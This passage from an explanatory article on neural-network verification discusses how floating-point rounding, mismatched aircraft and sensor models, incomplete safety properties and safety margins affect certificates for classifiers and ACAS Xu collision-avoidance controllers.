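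In an ordinary network, these errors are usually tiny. In single precision, which stores 24 binary digits, rounding changes a distance of just over half a metre by at most about 30 billionths of a metre. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for harmful rounding in three image classifiers that a formally verified tool had certified. The tool calculates exactly, but the classifiers run in single precision. Murray found pairs of inputs that broke a certificate, but only when the certificate covered changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found no violations at the distances normally used for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3.

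Rounding therefore matters little for a controller that stays well within its limits, but it matters more when a verifier with very tight bounds certifies a region as safe with almost no margin.

A preliminary test in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) suggests that such errors can go unnoticed. The test used nine instances from a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark designed to check whether tools give correct answers. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, but when Tsao and Talbot switched off its initial search for violations, it wrongly verified two of the nine instances. The search had apparently been catching violations that the proof stage would have missed, but it cannot find violations as well hidden as those in SoundnessBench. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, though a test this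 small cannot rule out an ordinary bug.

### What sound arithmetic costs

PyRAT rounds outward when it runs on an ordinary processor, which requires switching the processor's rounding mode repeatedly. In Tsao and Talbot's test, it settled only one of the nine instances this way, with five minutes allowed for each. On a graphics processor it settled three, but two of the verdicts were wrong. The software PyRAT uses there gives no control over rounding, so PyRAT's guarantee does not apply.

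Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, also rounds outward on graphics processors. It gave no wrong answers on nine instances, but it found violations in two and ran out of time on the other seven. These results don't yet show that it can prove much safe at a reasonable speed.

Murray's method is faster because it uses a single number for the network's sensitivity instead of following bounds through every neuron. Let $m$ be the gap between the score of the label the network chose and that of a competing label, and let $L$ limit how quickly this gap can change with the input. In exact arithmetic, no change of size up to $\varepsilon$ can alter the answer if $m > L\varepsilon$ for every competing label. Murray's check requires

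$$m > L\varepsilon + E$$

where $E$ allows for the worst rounding error at any input within that distance. An input that passes the first test but fails the second becomes an alarm. In a slower version, the tool also runs the network in double precision and uses the measured difference to reduce $E$.

| Task | Numbers per input | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified in single precision | With measurements |
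|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

On CIFAR-10, allowing for rounding removes more than half of the certificates. Nearly all of these removals are probably false alarms, since Murray's search found no violations there at the same distance. So many certificates are lost because rounding errors grow with the size of the values, and the input values are large compared with the changes that the certificate covers.

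Narrow networks lose much less. When Murray varied the width of the HIGGS network, the loss rose from 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per layer to 5.93 with 1,024. The ACAS Xu networks have only 50 per layer, so the loss for controllers of that kind is probably near the low end of this range.

ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost far more in Murray's comparison. On one character-recognition task, the share of inputs that it certified and the network labelled correctly fell from 54.5% to 0.7%, even though Murray had set it to undercount the rounding. ERAN adds an allowance for every multiplication, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor, while Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

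Neither tool lost any certificates in double precision, so an engineer who can run a small controller in double precision can avoid most of this loss. In half precision, which many devices use to save memory and energy, neither tool certified anything.

A verifier with sound arithmetic can still have bugs. A theorem prover has checked Murray's theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. Engineers could instead apply general software verifiers to the code that runs the network, including its number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that attempts to do this have had mixed results, because the tools scale poorly to large networks and give many wrong answers in some settings.

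### When the machine differs from the model

A verifier can calculate correctly and still miss a violation if its equations don't match the real system. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved two systems of neural networks safe under certain assumptions. One system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the other tells the pilot to turn. One assumption was that a pilot who receives a first instruction to climb accelerates upwards at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared until the aircraft is climbing fast enough. When the researchers loosened the limits on how the aircraft could move, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

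Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) provide a clearer case in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They analysed larger networks for the same climb-or-descend task, without any time limit. The system uses a separate network for each instruction that the pilot may already be following. Of the eight networks they checked with an intruder in level flight, only those for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. In one encounter, the system told the pilot to climb, then to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

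The researchers then let the intruder climb or descend. A partial search found violations even in the two networks that had passed. The proof for level flight was correct, but anyone who relied on it in ordinary traffic would have missed these violations.

Their soundness theorem is explicitly conditional on the aircraft model being right and the network verifier being sound. Their tool builds on nnenum, which Murray lists among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so even a proof without a time limit depends on rounding errors staying small.

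*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these aircraft systems as proof-of-concept implementations inspired by early prototypes. Their violations show how a proof can depend on its assumptions, but they are not evidence of faults in the systems in use on aircraft.

Sensor errors and delays also have to be in the model. The braking robot needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$. If its brakes respond only after $\tau$ seconds and its sensor can overstate the distance by $e$ metres, the measured distance has to satisfy

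$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2} + v\tau + e$$

At 1 metre per second, a check that ignores delay and sensor error accepts any distance of at least 0.5 metres. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a sensor error of 5 centimetres, the limit should be 0.65 metres, so the check can miss violations between 0.5 and 0.65 metres. The distance travelled during a delay grows with speed. The Tempe car travelled about 18 metres during its software's one-second delay.

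Whether a simplifying assumption is cautious depends on what the analysis is for. Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions when they analyzed ACAS Xu. This made the collisions they found more convincing, but it weakens the proof that a modified system is safe at high speed, since a real aircraft may turn late or measure the intruder's position wrongly.

### When the property leaves out the danger

Julian and Kochenderfer call single-pass properties, like those that Katz and colleagues checked on the ACAS Xu networks, "only sanity checks". *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes a 2017 attempt to verify a property closer to the real danger, which the researchers called "safeability". A network has this property if, whenever a collision is still avoidable, its advice never leads to a state where no later advice could prevent one. The researchers found thousands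 of violations in networks for the ACAS X family.

A property can also leave out part of the controller's behaviour. Teuber and colleagues excluded the advice "clear of conflict" from their analysis, as earlier work had done. Their verdict of "safe" therefore covers the instructions to climb, descend or hold back, but not cases in which the network wrongly indicates that there is no danger.

If a safety property applies only at certain moments, a check can miss a violation that happens between them. Bak and Tran check whether aircraft are within 500 feet of each other only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close at 2,400 feet per second, so they would be within 500 feet of each other for about 0.42 seconds. The whole collision could fall between two checks.

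### Safety margins and what they cost

Engineers can deal with gaps in the model by adding margins, but every margin causes false alarms. Bak and Tran point out that their analysis could cover the time between checks if they enlarged the sets of states. A crude way to cover that time is to enlarge the danger zone. The nearest check is never more than half a second away, and in that time the distance between the aircraft can change by at most 1,200 feet. If they are at least 1,700 feet apart at every check, they never come within 500 feet of each other.

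This removes the missed collisions between checks, but the new zone has more than 11 times the area of the old one. Aircraft that pass 1,000 feet apart now cause an alarm. Checking ten times a second would cause fewer false alarms, because the zone would need a radius of only 620 feet and would have about 1.5 times the original area. However, it would require ten times as many checks.

Too large a margin can remove all coverage, as it did in the slippery corridor. An engineer can find the largest workable margin by increasing it until the proof fails, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with the aircraft's accelerations and turn rates. This gives a range of conditions in which the guarantee holds, which the engineer can compare with measurements from the real machine. In the corridor, the result would be "safe for slips of up to 0.2 metres", which is more useful than "safe" alone.

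If the range is too narrow, the controller may have to become more cautious. Julian and Kochenderfer found that they could make their networks provably safe by lowering the penalty for alerts in the scores the networks learn from. This makes the system alert the pilot more readily, which can lead to unnecessary warnings.
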